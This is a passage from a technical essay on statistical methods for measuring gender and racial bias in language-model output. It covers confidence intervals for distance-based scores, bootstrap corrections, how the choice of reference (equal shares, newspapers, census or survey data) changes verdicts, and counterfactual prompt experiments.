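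Pairing the scores by headline could change the result for race. ChatGPT's score is 0.0108 lower than davinci's, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.003 to 0.024 if the scores are treated as independent. If both models had scores for the same headlines, the interval would exclude zero when the correlation between their distances was more than about 0.35. Fang and colleagues don't report paired comparisons, so we don't know the correlation. Fewer headlines would have scores for both models, and the difference on those headlines might not be 0.0108.

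Using only shared headlines also means that neither model gets an easier set, but it doesn't equalise article length. The earlier coin-toss calculation put the effect of length on the gap between ChatGPT and davinci at up to 0.010, which is well inside the interval from 0.0035 to 0.0265. The interval is evidence that the two models have different expected scores, but they could still differ because one model writes longer articles.

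Seven models make 21 possible pairs. Even if no two models really differed, we would expect about one of the 21 intervals to exclude zero by chance, so a researcher who tests every pair should use wider intervals.

### Why excluding zero doesn't show bias

Unlike with most statistics, a confidence interval that excludes zero is almost no evidence of an effect when the statistic is an averaged distance. Even if two writers have identical tendencies, the average distance expected by chance is usually above zero.

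A few nonzero distances can be enough for the interval to exclude zero. If 3,590 of 3,594 generated articles match the newspaper's shares exactly and the other four each have a distance of 1, the average distance is 0.0011 and the standard error is just under 0.0006, so the normal interval excludes zero. It would also exclude zero if the four distances were only 0.01.

A test for bias requires a quantity that averages zero when there is no bias. The signed difference has this property, but it misses errors that go in both directions because they cancel out.

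If each headline has a second human-written article, a researcher can measure the distance from the newspaper article to the model's article and to the second human article, then subtract the human article's distance from the model's. This gives one number per headline, positive or negative, and the normal formula applies to these numbers. If the second article is about as long as the model's, an interval entirely above zero would mean that the model differs from the newspaper more than another journalist does.

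The corrected squared gaps from the previous section work the same way. Each pair or headline contributes one number that may be negative, and the average has an ordinary confidence interval.

### When resampling adds more chance

A bootstrap that redraws the words within each article would make this problem worse. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the problem for classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "spam" and "not spam". Researchers often measure a classifier's accuracy for each demographic group and then summarise the differences, for instance as the gap between the best and worst groups. Lum and colleagues tested six such summaries, and all overstated the true differences.

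This has the same cause as the chance level in news articles, except that small groups of people take the place of articles with few group words.

Lum and colleagues show that the measured variance between groups equals, on average, the true variance plus the mean sampling variance of the groups. Suppose there are 100 groups of 50 people, and the classifier is right 80% of the time in every group. The true variance is zero, but the measured variance averages 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, which corresponds to a standard deviation of almost 6 percentage points between groups. Subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance removes this excess, and in simulations the corrected values were centred on the true variance.

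The correction stopped working when the researchers bootstrapped it. They redrew people within each group, which adds a new chance error to an accuracy that already contains one. The variance across groups in a redrawn sample therefore averages about 0.0063, roughly twice the original excess, and the correction subtracts only about half of it. Their *double-corrected* estimator subtracts both parts. For a group of $n$ people with a redrawn accuracy of $Y^*$, the amount to subtract is

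$$\frac{2Y^*(1-Y^*)}{n} - \frac{Y^*(1-Y^*)}{n^2},$$

averaged over the groups.

Lum and colleagues then simulated each of four situations 1,000 times and counted how often the 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90, and their true accuracies were either all 80% or spread evenly from 10% to 90%.

| Group sizes | True accuracies | No correction | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
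|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the classifier performed equally well for all groups, the true variance was zero, and the ordinary interval never contained it in 2,000 runs. The double-corrected interval contained it more than 95% of the time, probably because a variance can't be negative, so an interval can miss zero only by being too high.

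The problem also affected real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared how often it correctly identified high earners of different races and ages. The uncorrected intervals for the variance between groups excluded zero, which suggested a clear disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero for both race and age.

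In news articles, group words correspond to people and articles correspond to groups. The article bootstrap redraws whole pairs without changing the words in each article, so it doesn't add a second layer of chance. The redrawn averages centre on the observed score, which still contains the original layer, so the interval still surrounds the wrong number for measuring bias. A researcher who corrects the squared gap within each pair before redrawing whole pairs needs only that one correction.

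The added layer of chance error appears whenever someone resamples the data used to calculate a distance and recomputes it, as Czolgowski and Iyasele did with survey respondents. It matters most when a model's answers are close to people's. When nearly all the probability mass moves in one direction, as from a model's 5s up to people's 9s and 10s, chance errors mostly cancel and don't inflate the distance much.

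### The set-level distance when nothing differs

The set-level distance needs separate treatment because it isn't an average of one number per pair. Changing one article can change how all the others match up.

The measured distance is also too large on average in finite samples, but using more articles usually reduces this excess. If the female shares in both collections were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected distance would be about $0.44/\sqrt{N}$ for independent collections of $N$ articles each, or 0.044 for 100 articles and 0.004 for 10,000.

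Adding more articles doesn't bring the distance to zero if the two writers use different numbers of group words per article. Suppose every generated article has one gender word and every newspaper article has two, with each word's gender chosen by coin toss. The generated shares are all 0 or 1, but about half of the newspaper shares are 0.5. As the number of articles grows, the set-level distance approaches 0.25, because articles with fewer gender words have more extreme shares.

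The uncertainty of the Wasserstein distance is harder to estimate than that of the averaged paired distance. Sommerfeld and Munk show that the ordinary bootstrap fails when the two underlying distributions are equal, because the distance behaves like an absolute value, which has a kink at zero.

Suppose we measure a single gap between a model and a newspaper that have the same true mean share, and the observed gap is +0.015 by chance, with a standard error of 0.01. The true distance is 0, so the observed distance can only be too high. The bootstrap adds new noise to the observed gap, as if it were the true gap, so the redrawn distances fall on both sides of 0.015. About 95% of them fall between 0.001 and 0.035, an interval that excludes the true distance.

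With 100 times as many articles, the standard error would be 0.001 and the observed gap might be +0.0015. Both would be a tenth as large, but the gap would still be 1.5 standard errors, so a larger sample doesn't fix the method.

### Redrawing fewer articles

One fix is to redraw only $k$ articles from each collection of $n$, where $k$ is much smaller than $n$. Smaller samples are noisier, so the chance gap in the original data is smaller relative to the noise. In the example, suppose the standard error of 0.01 came from 10,000 articles. The gap of 0.015 is then 1.5 standard errors. If a researcher redraws only 400 articles, the standard error rises to 0.05 and the gap falls to 0.3 standard errors. The redrawn distances then behave much more like distances between two samples from equal distributions.

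The last step is to scale the results back to the full sample. If $\hat{W}$ is the observed distance and $W^*$ a redrawn one, the interval runs from

$$\hat{W} - \sqrt{\tfrac{k}{n}}\;q_{97.5} \quad \text{to} \quad \hat{W} - \sqrt{\tfrac{k}{n}}\;q_{2.5},$$

where $q_{2.5}$ and $q_{97.5}$ are percentiles of $W^* - \hat{W}$. Any part of the interval below zero can be cut off.

Sommerfeld and Munk prove that this works as $n$ grows, provided that $k$ also grows but $k/n$ shrinks to zero. They leave open which $k$ to use for a particular collection. The original failure returns if $k$ is too close to $n$, and the redrawn samples represent the collection poorly if $k$ is too small. With 10,000 articles, many values of $k$ avoid both problems, but with 200 there may be none. It is sensible to try several values and check that the interval doesn't change much.

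Another repair uses samples of full size but works only for testing whether the distributions are equal. Instead of recomputing the distance, it measures how far each redrawn sample strays from the collection it came from. For word shares, let $\hat{F}$ and $\hat{G}$ be the cumulative curves of the generated and newspaper articles, and $F^*$ and $G^*$ the redrawn ones. The statistic is

$$\int \left|(F^* - \hat{F}) - (G^* - \hat{G})\right|dt.$$

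Subtracting the original curves removes the gap between them, so the resulting values show how large the distance would typically be if the distributions were equal. If the observed distance exceeds 95% of these values, the test rejects equality.

Sommerfeld and Munk state their main results for two independent samples, but note that their techniques extend to dependent pairs. The two samples here are dependent because each generated article shares a headline with its newspaper article, so each redraw should again keep the pairs together.

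Whether two distributions are equal is often less interesting than how far apart they are. Sommerfeld and Munk use the example of a study of gut bacteria, with four samples taken from each of three people at different times. Even two samples from one person usually differ significantly, so testing for equality reveals little. They computed confidence intervals for all 66 distances between samples and found that distances within a person were significantly smaller than distances between people. For news, one could similarly check whether two newspapers are closer to each other than a model is to either of them.

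### What the central limit theorems cover

If two distributions clearly differ, a normal confidence interval for the Wasserstein distance may be available. Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2018), in *A Central Limit Theorem for L_p transportation cost*, prove a normal approximation for values on a line when the transportation cost has the form $|x-y|^p$ with $p$ greater than 1. With $p = 2$, for example, moving a share of the distribution twice as far costs four times as much. They also give a formula for estimating the standard error from the data.

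Several conditions stand between this theorem and the set-level distance for news:

- The set-level distance uses the cost $|x-y|$, which is $p = 1$, and the theorem doesn't include that case.
- The values must have no gaps in their range. Word shares do have gaps, because an article with four group words can only have a share of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.
- The basic theorem describes variation around the distance's average value in samples of that size, which includes any upward bias. Centring the interval on the true distance takes further smoothness conditions.
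- The two distributions must differ, since the estimated spread shrinks to nothing as they become equal.

Del Barrio and colleagues simulated the case $p = 1$. They drew samples from two bell curves whose centres were one standard deviation apart and ran a test that should wrongly reject in 5% of cases. The actual rate was 6.2% with 50 values per sample and 4.7% with 2,000. These results are encouraging, but the simulation did not cover distributions that have gaps or are nearly equal.

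Sommerfeld and Munk's theorem suits word shares better in this respect, because it covers distributions with finitely many possible values. But the limit isn't always normal, even when the distributions differ. If the two cumulative curves coincide over some range of shares, for example because the same fraction of articles in each collection has no female words, the kink remains in that range. A normal interval or an ordinary bootstrap can then be somewhat inaccurate.

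The test that del Barrio and colleagues simulated has as its null hypothesis that the distance is at least some threshold, so rejecting it is evidence that the distance is smaller. A developer who wanted to show that a model's word shares are close to a newspaper's could set a tolerance of, for example, 0.05 and try to reject the hypothesis that the distance is at least that large. A small or noisy sample would make rejection harder, whereas a developer could pass an ordinary test of equality just by collecting too few articles.

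## How the score changes with the reference

Suppose 30% of the group words in a model's news articles are female. The distance is 0.20 from equal shares, 0.03 from a newspaper with 27% female words, and 0.21 from a population that is 51% female. The model uses too few female words compared with equal shares, but slightly too many compared with the newspaper.

Changing the reference can also reverse the ranking of two models. In the table, Model H is the model above, and Model J is a second invented model with a female share of 45%.

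| Reference | Female share in the reference | Model H (30%) | Model J (45%) | Closer to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.20 | 0.05 | J |
| Newspaper | 27% | 0.03 | 0.18 | H |
| Population | 51% | 0.21 | 0.06 | J |

With two groups, the ranking switches when the reference passes the midpoint between the two models' shares, here 37.5%. Real newspapers can come close to that point, as in Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues' sample, where 36.9% of the gendered pronouns in New York Times articles were female. With that reference, Model H would score only slightly better than Model J, at 0.069 compared with 0.081.

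### Biased compared with what?

Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, argue that bias is always relative, so anyone measuring it must state what "no bias" would look like. Their example is a translation model that exactly reproduces the properties of its training data. The model is unbiased relative to that data but may be biased relative to society if the data was. They distinguish references that express an ideal (such as equal shares), references that describe society as it is (such as US labour statistics), and technical references (such as a model's training data).

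Their own framework has three steps. The researcher counts how often a concept such as "scientist" occurs together with each group, turns the counts into shares, and measures the distance from whatever reference shares the researcher has supplied. If the counts for two groups are $a_1$ and $a_2$, with $a_1$ the larger, and the reference is equal shares, the result is

$$\frac{a_1 - a_2}{a_1 + a_2}.$$

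Apart from scaling, this is the plain difference between groups that several older measures reported. Those measures had assumed equal shares without stating it. (Bommasani and Liang leave out the factor of one half, so their scores are twice the total variation distance.)

Comparing generated text with a technical reference can show whether training or text generation added bias, which a comparison with an ideal can't. Bommasani and Liang compared 250,000 texts generated by GPT-2 with the model's training data. The generated text was marginally less gender-biased than the data, even though the model's internal representations were more biased. This comparison can help a developer decide where to intervene, but a reader of the generated text has little reason to treat GPT-2's training data as a standard of fairness.

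Bommasani and Liang see the free choice of reference as a strength, because people with different views of fairness can use the same formula. But it also allows a developer to look at the scores first and then pick the reference that gives the most favorable one. Fixing the reference in advance or reporting scores for several references prevents this, but just stating which reference was used does not.

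### Equal shares and the HELM metric

Equal shares are not based on human text, so no newspaper's habits can affect the standard. They are also the same for every model, language and year. They are most convincing when the prompt doesn't specify a group. For example, a model might write 1,000 stories about "a doctor" and make 800 of the doctors men, even though nobody asked for more men than women.

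The best-known metric of this kind is the demographic representation metric in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which tested 30 models in 2022. Its purpose is to detect groups that a model mentions too rarely or too often. It adds up the group words in all of a model's outputs and takes the total variation distance between the pooled shares and equal shares. In the paper's worked example, four generated sentences contain five male words (his, he, his, father, son) and two female ones (her, daughter). The female share is 2/7, or 0.286, so the distance is 0.214. (The formula printed with the example has a stray factor of one half and would give 0.161, but the stated result is correct.)

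When the reference is equal shares, the maximum score for $k$ groups is $1 - 1/k$, which occurs when every group word belongs to the same group. The maximum is 0.5 for two groups and 2/3 for three, so a gender score of 0.4 is 80% of the maximum, while a race score of 0.4 with three groups is 60% of it. When the reference is a matched news article, the maximum is 1 for any number of groups.

HELM found that bias was low on average and similar across models. Pooling may account for some of this, since biases in opposite directions cancel out. The tasks also matter, because some ask for a summary of a given text, and a faithful summary will mostly repeat the gender balance of its source. Bommasani and Liang, whose measures HELM adopted, still described them in 2024 as HELM's default bias metrics, but it is unclear whether HELM reports them for current models.

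Equal shares also depend on the number of groups. If the groups are White, Black and Asian, the Asian share that counts as unbiased is one third. Splitting Asian into East Asian and South Asian gives each of the four groups a quarter, so the combined Asian share rises to one half. Population statistics don't have this problem, because the shares of the two new groups add up to the old share.

### The men's World Cup

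Fang and colleagues reject equal shares as the reference. They give the example of an article about Argentina winning the men's World Cup in 2022, which will contain mostly male words because the players are men. Measured against equal shares, an accurate report would score close to 0.5. They would ideally take the reference from unbiased content, but they concede that completely unbiased content may not exist, so they use news from agencies with a high reputation for accuracy and impartiality.

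Matched journalism compares the model's text for each headline with a journalist's article about the same event. Its main advantage is that a difference between the two can't come from the choice of subject.

The World Cup example is less of a problem for a pooled metric like HELM's, because articles about women's sport can balance those about men's if the prompts include enough of them. If a researcher takes headlines from a sports section that covers mostly men, the pooled share will be far from equal even for a model that reports every match correctly.

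*Coverage bias* is bias in which events and people a news outlet chooses to report on, while *presentation bias* is bias in how it writes about them, including whom it quotes and how prominently. Matching by headline holds coverage fixed, since the model writes about the men's final only because the newspaper did. The comparison therefore doesn't require the newspaper's coverage to be unbiased, but it also can't detect bias in that coverage.

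It does require unbiased presentation. Fang and colleagues cite research showing that when a man and a woman contribute equally to an event, news reports tend to mention the man's contribution first. Word order doesn't affect a word count, but a similar tendency to favor men when choosing whom to quote would. Suppose a newspaper quotes three men and one woman on a subject that has as many female experts as male ones, and the group words follow the same ratio. A model that copies this ratio scores 0, while one that quotes two men and two women scores 0.25.

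How biased is the news? Ibrahim, Zaffar and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Racial and Gender Bias*, studied about 123,000 images and 441,000 articles that The New York Times and Fox News published between 2012 and 2022. They took the images from the arts, food, travel and sport sections. Men outnumbered women in all four sections of both outlets, and images of women were also smaller on average. White people made up the large majority in every section. The two outlets still differed a lot:

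| Measure | New York Times | Fox News |
|---|---|---|
| Men, share of sports images | 81.5% | 89% |
| Black people, share of sports images | 25% | 33% |
| Articles on disease associated with Asian people | 34.7% | over 60% |
| Articles on poverty associated with Black people, 2020–2022 | about 40% | over 80% |

The gender results cover only images, so they don't give a female word share for either outlet. The race results are rougher, because the programs that assigned race agreed with the majority of human coders 70% of the time for images and 73% for text, compared with 98% for gender in images.

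Most of this imbalance looks like coverage bias. The share of men in sports images depends heavily on which sports an outlet follows, and Fang and colleagues' design passes that choice on to the model. The smaller images of women are closer to presentation bias, the kind that would distort a matched comparison. So the evidence doesn't invalidate matched journalism as a reference, but a model that scores zero could still be reproducing a newspaper's bias. Race scores could also be quite different if the reference were Fox News articles instead of articles from The New York Times and Reuters.

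### Population and labour statistics

Comparing a model with a newspaper won't reveal a slant they share. Comparing it with population statistics can, because those count people whether or not journalists write about them. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* describes how some researchers compare the people shown in generated images of each occupation with official labour statistics and treat any deviation as unfair. The finding in the paper's title suggests that many users would agree with that standard, at least for images.

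The case for using real-world statistics as the reference is strongest when groups differ and the differences matter. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* compared 36,000 generated descriptions of patients with published US statistics on 18 medical conditions. The median overrepresentation of Black patients was 44% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1. Equal shares would be a poor reference here because some diseases are more common in some groups, and a medical student who learned from balanced examples would get the rates wrong.

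Choosing the reference population is much harder for news. Suppose women are 51% of a country's residents, 35% of its members of parliament and 20% of those who spoke in a particular debate. If a report on the debate has a female share of 30%, its distance from these references is 0.21, 0.05 and 0.10 respectively. The speakers are the fairest standard for judging the reporter, but using them reveals the least about women's exclusion from politics, because the 20% already reflects that exclusion.

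The units also differ, since official statistics count people and word shares count words. The categories may not match either. *Race- and gender-based under-representation of creative contributors* uses the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey as its benchmark and notes that the survey records how people identify themselves, whereas the study's labels record how others perceive them. The survey's sex variable also provides no benchmark for nonbinary people.

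*Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) compared the characters in model-written stories with a population reference, the US Census. One prompt was for a story about "an American star student" who helps a struggling classmate. Because the character is American, the US population is a natural standard. The study also searched the stories for words such as "Samoa", "Muscogee" and "pansexual". Such words were rare, and words for most Native and Pacific Islander nations and most sexualities never appeared.

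These omissions would barely change the total variation distance. If a model never mentions a group that makes up 1% of the population, that adds at most 0.01. Dividing the group's share in the stories by its share in the population works better, because the result is 0 for a missing group of any size. Using equal shares as the reference gives small groups too much weight, since a model would have to mention the smallest of 50 groups as often as the largest to match it.

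### Surveys of what people believe

Surveys can cover things for which official statistics are missing or poor, such as who usually cooks at home. They also show what readers in a particular country would find normal. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* surveyed 695 people (205 in India, 260 in Kenya, 200 in Nigeria and only 30 in the United States). Respondents were asked who most often performs each role in their country, not who should. American respondents strongly associated secretaries with women, while Indian respondents associated them with men, so a single worldwide reference would be wrong for at least one of these countries.

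Where possible, the researchers checked the survey against labour statistics. For 12 occupations, the correlation was 0.95 in the United States but only 0.42 in India. It rose to 0.89 for five formal Indian occupations, such as doctor and teacher. The researchers attributed the remaining disagreement to informal work, where official surveys undercount women. If they are right, popular belief is the better reference for those jobs. But the respondents came from Facebook advertisements and were younger, more urban and better educated than the general population, so some of the disagreement could come from the sample.

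In the study, the direction of the bias also depends on the reference. The protagonists in the generated media were 66% male on average. That is 22 points above the 44% that the same models implied when the researchers asked them directly and 16 points above an equal split, but 9 points below the roughly 75% in film and television. The researchers advise reading the comparison with the direct answers only as a rough indication, because they had to convert a five-point scale into percentages.

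Improving a model by one standard can make it worse by another. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 to include balanced representation across genders, the correlation between its output and the local surveys fell from 0.45 to −0.22. Matching a survey reproduces current patterns, including ones that people in the country may be trying to change, but matching an equal split imposes the developer's values on them. The researchers call the choice between the two a value judgement for deployers, policymakers and the affected communities.

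Survey references can also be very small. Czolgowski and Iyasele kept every demographic group with at least ten respondents in the World Values Survey, but ten people are too few to represent a group's opinions accurately. As an illustration, if a group's answers were spread evenly over the ten-point scale, a model with exactly the right distribution would still be about 0.10 away from a random sample of ten respondents, compared with 0.02 for a sample of 300. Scores for small and large groups therefore aren't directly comparable.

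Sometimes the right reference isn't available. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared the Polish model Bielik-11B with people in Slovakia because the survey wave they used didn't include Poland. They had expected that models might fit their home countries best, but none did. Bielik's average distance was 0.173 for Chinese groups, 0.249 for Slovak groups and 0.288 for American groups.

Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute this to how concentrated the reference answers are rather than to any affinity with China. On the importance of God, 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1, the lowest answer, while Slovak and American answers were more spread out. Models tend to repeat one or two answers, and such a model can only do well if people's answers are concentrated too. If everyone in a country answers 2 and a model always answers 1, the distance is 0.11. If people's answers are spread evenly from 1 to 10, a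 model that always gives the same answer has a distance of at least 0.28.

This explanation fits Bielik, which gave low answers for Chinese groups, but it fits Google's Gemma3-12B less well. The paper describes Gemma as answering 7 for nearly every group, and the average Chinese answer was 2.8. The distance can't be smaller than the gap between the averages, which is about 0.47 after scaling. The paper reports 0.199, so either the description or the score must be inaccurate.

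### Two human datasets, two verdicts

Even references of the same type can differ. In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu (2025) studied masculine generics in French, where a masculine noun such as "les étudiants" (the students) can refer to a mixed group. They gave six models everyday questions and instructions that contained no masculine generics. On average, 27.6% of the responses contained at least one.

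The researchers compared six models with two sets of human-written answers. One came from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written to train chatbots, and the other from a question desk on French Wikipedia. All six models used masculine generics in more of their responses than the OpenAssistant writers did, but most had rates similar to or lower than those of the Wikipedia writers. The models therefore appear to amplify the bias when compared with the first dataset but not the second.

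The difference between the two datasets largely disappears when the analysis includes only responses that mention people. The rate is then about 69% to 76% for every model and both human datasets, with overlapping confidence intervals. The OpenAssistant writers had the lowest rate across all responses, apparently because many of their answers didn't mention anyone. When they did refer to people, they used the highest share of masculine generics, at 64.8% of their nouns for people, compared with 60.8% for the Wikipedia writers and 54% to 59% for the models.

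The OpenAssistant dataset was also small, with 311 question-and-answer pairs after filtering, compared with 2,600 from Wikipedia. Doyen and Todirascu recommend larger human datasets for future comparisons, but size alone wouldn't be enough, because the two groups of writers were answering different kinds of questions.

In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) compared seven models with human writing in five registers, or varieties of language tied to a situation: conversation, academic papers, how-to guides, fiction and BBC news. They measured 67 grammatical features, such as past-tense verbs and nominalizations, but didn't count group words.

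The ranking of the models depended on the register. Alibaba's Qwen models were closest to people in conversation, fiction and news, while the Swiss model Apertus 70B was closest in academic papers and how-to guides. Rewording the prompts didn't change the ranking in conversation, the only register in which the researchers tried it. If a model's closeness to people in word shares also depends on the register, as it did for grammar, a model that matches newspapers well may still be far from human fiction.

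### Testing how much the reference matters

The most direct test is to replace the reference and recompute every score. There is also a limit on how much can change. Let $p_i$ be the group shares of a model's article on headline $i$, and let $q_i$ and $r_i$ be those of two human-written articles on the same event. Then

$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} TV(p_i,q_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} TV(p_i,r_i)\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} TV(q_i,r_i).$$

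If the two sets of human articles are 0.05 apart on average, switching the reference from one to the other can change a model's score by at most 0.05. This follows from the triangle inequality, which says that the distance between two points is never greater than the distance through a third. Two models can swap ranks only if their scores differ by at most 0.10, because one score could rise by 0.05 while the other falls by 0.05.

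We can apply this to Fang and colleagues' gender scores if we ignore differences in which headlines they scored. The scores for ChatGPT and GPT-2 differ by 0.167, so their order can't change if a second newspaper's articles are, on average, less than 0.083 away from the first's. The scores for ChatGPT and GPT-3-davinci differ by 0.015, so the limit is below 0.008, and two journalists are unlikely to agree that closely. The order might still hold, because the inequality describes the worst case, but only a recalculation could rule out a reversal.

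**Outlets.** Fang and colleagues' data already contains two references, The New York Times and Reuters, so one could compute the scores for each separately. The results would need careful interpretation because the outlets differ in subjects (the Reuters articles are mostly business and finance) as well as style. Suppose two newspapers both average a female share of 20% in business articles and 40% in culture articles. If half of the first newspaper's articles are about business and the rest are about culture, its overall average is 30%. If 90% of the second's are about business and the rest are about culture, its average is 22%. The 8-point gap comes entirely from the mix of subjects, so a fair comparison of outlets has to give each subject the same weight in both.

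A reference from a single year can capture a news event instead of a lasting pattern. In Ibrahim and colleagues' data, 50.7% of Fox News articles on poverty were associated with Black people over the whole decade, but that share was over 80% in 2020 to 2022. The association between Asian people and disease coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic.

Picking a period for a new study involves a trade-off. A model may score well on older articles because it has memorized them, or on newer ones because another model helped to write them. Fang and colleagues' articles were too recent to be in the models' training data. Nieth and colleagues used only texts from before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so that no chatbot could have written them. For a model trained on text from after that date, no article can meet both conditions unless the developer deliberately left it out of the training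 data.

A model's female share could be 10 points too high in arts articles and 10 points too low in politics articles, and these errors would cancel in the overall signed difference. Reporting each newspaper section separately would reveal them, but the confidence intervals would be wider.

Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate samples of human texts from the same register and measured the distance between them. This shows how large the distance can be without any model-generated text. The distances fell sharply as the samples grew from 50 to 400 texts, so the researchers used samples of 600. Every model's texts were further from the human texts than two human samples typically were from each other.

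The same procedure works for word shares, using either the set-level distance or the gap in mean share. The distance between two random samples from one newspaper shows how much is due to sampling. The distance between samples from two newspapers with the same mix of subjects also reflects real disagreement between journalists. Suppose the female share is 27% at one newspaper and 33% at another. The newspapers are 0.06 apart, and Model H, at 30%, is 0.03 from each. If a distance of 0.03 is enough to call Model H biased, then each newspaper, at twice that distance from the other, is also biased by the other's standard.

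## Experiments that change the prompt, the input or the training data

A matched comparison measures how far a model's articles are from a journalist's, but the articles differ in many ways besides how they treat men and women. ChatGPT's articles, for example, were less than half as long as the newspapers'. An experiment instead compares the same model's output under different conditions. A researcher might ask for a story about Emily, then for the same story about Jake. The topic stays the same, and the length usually changes little because the same model wrote both.

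The reference distribution is then the model's own output for the other name, so the researcher doesn't need an unbiased newspaper for comparison. But they still have to decide that changing the name should make no difference.

### Bakers and accountants

In an early experiment of this kind, in 2019, Huang and colleagues had GPT-2 continue the words "My friend is a baker, and we" 1,000 times, then did the same with "accountant". A program scored the sentiment of each continuation. The texts about bakers were more positive, and the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.13.

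The full experiment used ten such openings for each of three attributes. Huang and colleagues filled them in with 10 countries, 29 occupations or 34 first names (17 female and 17 male). They generated 1,000 continuations of each completed opening, which came to 290,000 texts for occupations alone.

They summarised the results in two scores. The *individual fairness* score compares texts with the same opening:

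$$I.F. = \frac{2}{M K (K-1)} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{a<b} W(P_a^m, P_b^m).$$

Here $M$ is the number of openings, $K$ is the number of countries, occupations or names, and $P_a^m$ is the distribution of sentiment when opening $m$ contains the word $a$. For occupations, the score is the average of 4,060 distances (406 pairs of occupations times ten openings).

The *group fairness* score combines the openings first. It compares each group's texts with all texts:

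$$G.F. = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{a} W(P_a, P_{\text{all}}).$$

For names, there are only two groups, so $K$ is 2.

If bakers get warmer texts than accountants after one opening and colder texts after another, the individual score counts both gaps, but they can cancel in the group score, as they can in a set-level distance. The group score is also smaller because it compares each group with the combined distribution. With two groups of equal size, that distribution is halfway between them, so a group score of 0.05 for names means that the female and male texts are 0.10 apart.

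Huang and colleagues tried a long list of countries on their own model and kept ones that tended to produce the most positive or most negative text, such as Denmark and Syria. The country scores therefore describe extremes, and two countries picked at random would probably differ less.

They also trained two models, one on news and one on Wikipedia, then trained them further to reduce the bias. People then rated 50 continuations for each of four prompts. The distance fell from 0.333 to 0.056 between "designer" and "accountant", and from 0.291 to 0.155 between "Libya" and "Iceland". With 50 texts on each side, chance would produce a distance of about 0.06 if the ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 1. So the gap between the occupations may have disappeared, but much of the gap between the countries probably remained.

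However, a model can also score low by ignoring the changed word, and one that ignores it completely would score zero. When Huang and colleagues made the extra training too strong, one model wrote almost the same text for "sheriff" as for "designer", and the text fitted neither job.

### Would a paraphrase do the same?

Language models often change their answers when a prompt changes in any way. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave DeepSeek-R1 919 medical exam questions about patients. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answer in 14.9% of cases, and rewording one sentence while keeping the gender changed it in 14.1%. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate is not by itself evidence of a serious gender bias.

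The paraphrase serves the same purpose in an experiment as the chance level does in matched articles. It measures how much the output changes when nothing relevant has changed. Yang and colleagues recommend that the paraphrase change about as many words as the gender swap, since larger edits tend to have larger effects. When they added such a baseline to an earlier study of medical decisions, the effect of gender or writing style was significant in only 5 of 120 tests.

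In another experiment, models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, and Yang and colleagues found a clear gender bias even after the baseline correction. There they could use a signed measure, which detects a small shift in one direction more easily than a count of changed answers does.

Huang and colleagues had no paraphrase baseline. Sampling error can't explain the distance of 0.13 between bakers and accountants. With 1,000 texts on each side, it would contribute only about 0.014, again assuming evenly spread scores. But "My friend is a baker" and "A friend of mine is a baker" might also produce texts with different sentiment, and generating more texts wouldn't remove that difference. We would need to know how large that difference is before attributing the whole 0.13 to the occupation.

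In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) ranked five newer models using a version of the sentiment test and two other bias tests, and the three rankings differed. For nationality, Llama 3.1 8B came third on sentiment, second when another model judged its answers, and last on a set of multiple-choice questions.

Small samples could be part of the reason. Berrayana and colleagues made about 300 prompts from ten templates, or roughly ten per nationality, and scored each model by the largest distance between any two nationalities. If each prompt produced one text, chance alone could lead to a distance of around 0.14 between a single pair of nationalities, and the largest of several hundred such distances would be higher.

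### Changing who is in the news

Summarizing a news article is a more realistic test than completing a sentence, but the article may already be unbalanced. In *Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert (2023) found that only about a third of the group words in a widely used set of CNN and Daily Mail articles were female. Articles with more male words were more often about sport, and those with more female words about family.

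To see how much this matters, the researchers wrote four simple summarizing programs with known biases and scored them by the total variation distance between pooled shares.

| How the program picks sentences | Distance from equal shares | Distance from the source articles' shares |
|---|---|---|
| Three at random | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| The first three | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Six from sports articles, one from family articles, three from others | 0.26 | 0.14 |
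| The most male sentences in sports articles, the most female in family articles | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The last program is explicitly sexist, but it scores as the least biased when the reference is equal shares, because the women it adds to the family summaries bring women's total share close to half. Using the source articles as the reference corrects the first two rows but not the last two. The program that favours sports articles does not use gender at all, and it still scores worse than the sexist one. So even a score that uses a reference taken from the input can fail to separate how much a model favours a topic from how it treats men and women.

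Steen and Markert therefore changed the articles. They took 683 newswire stories in which human annotators had already marked every mention of each person, and replaced first names, pronouns and titles to make people male or female. Surnames and the rest of the text stayed the same. They made 20 versions of each story, or 13,660 inputs, with half the people in each version male and half female. A second set of the same size made everyone in a story male or everyone female. (*HALF*, a 2025 benchmark, later reused one male and one female version of each story, as *HALF* (2025) describes.)

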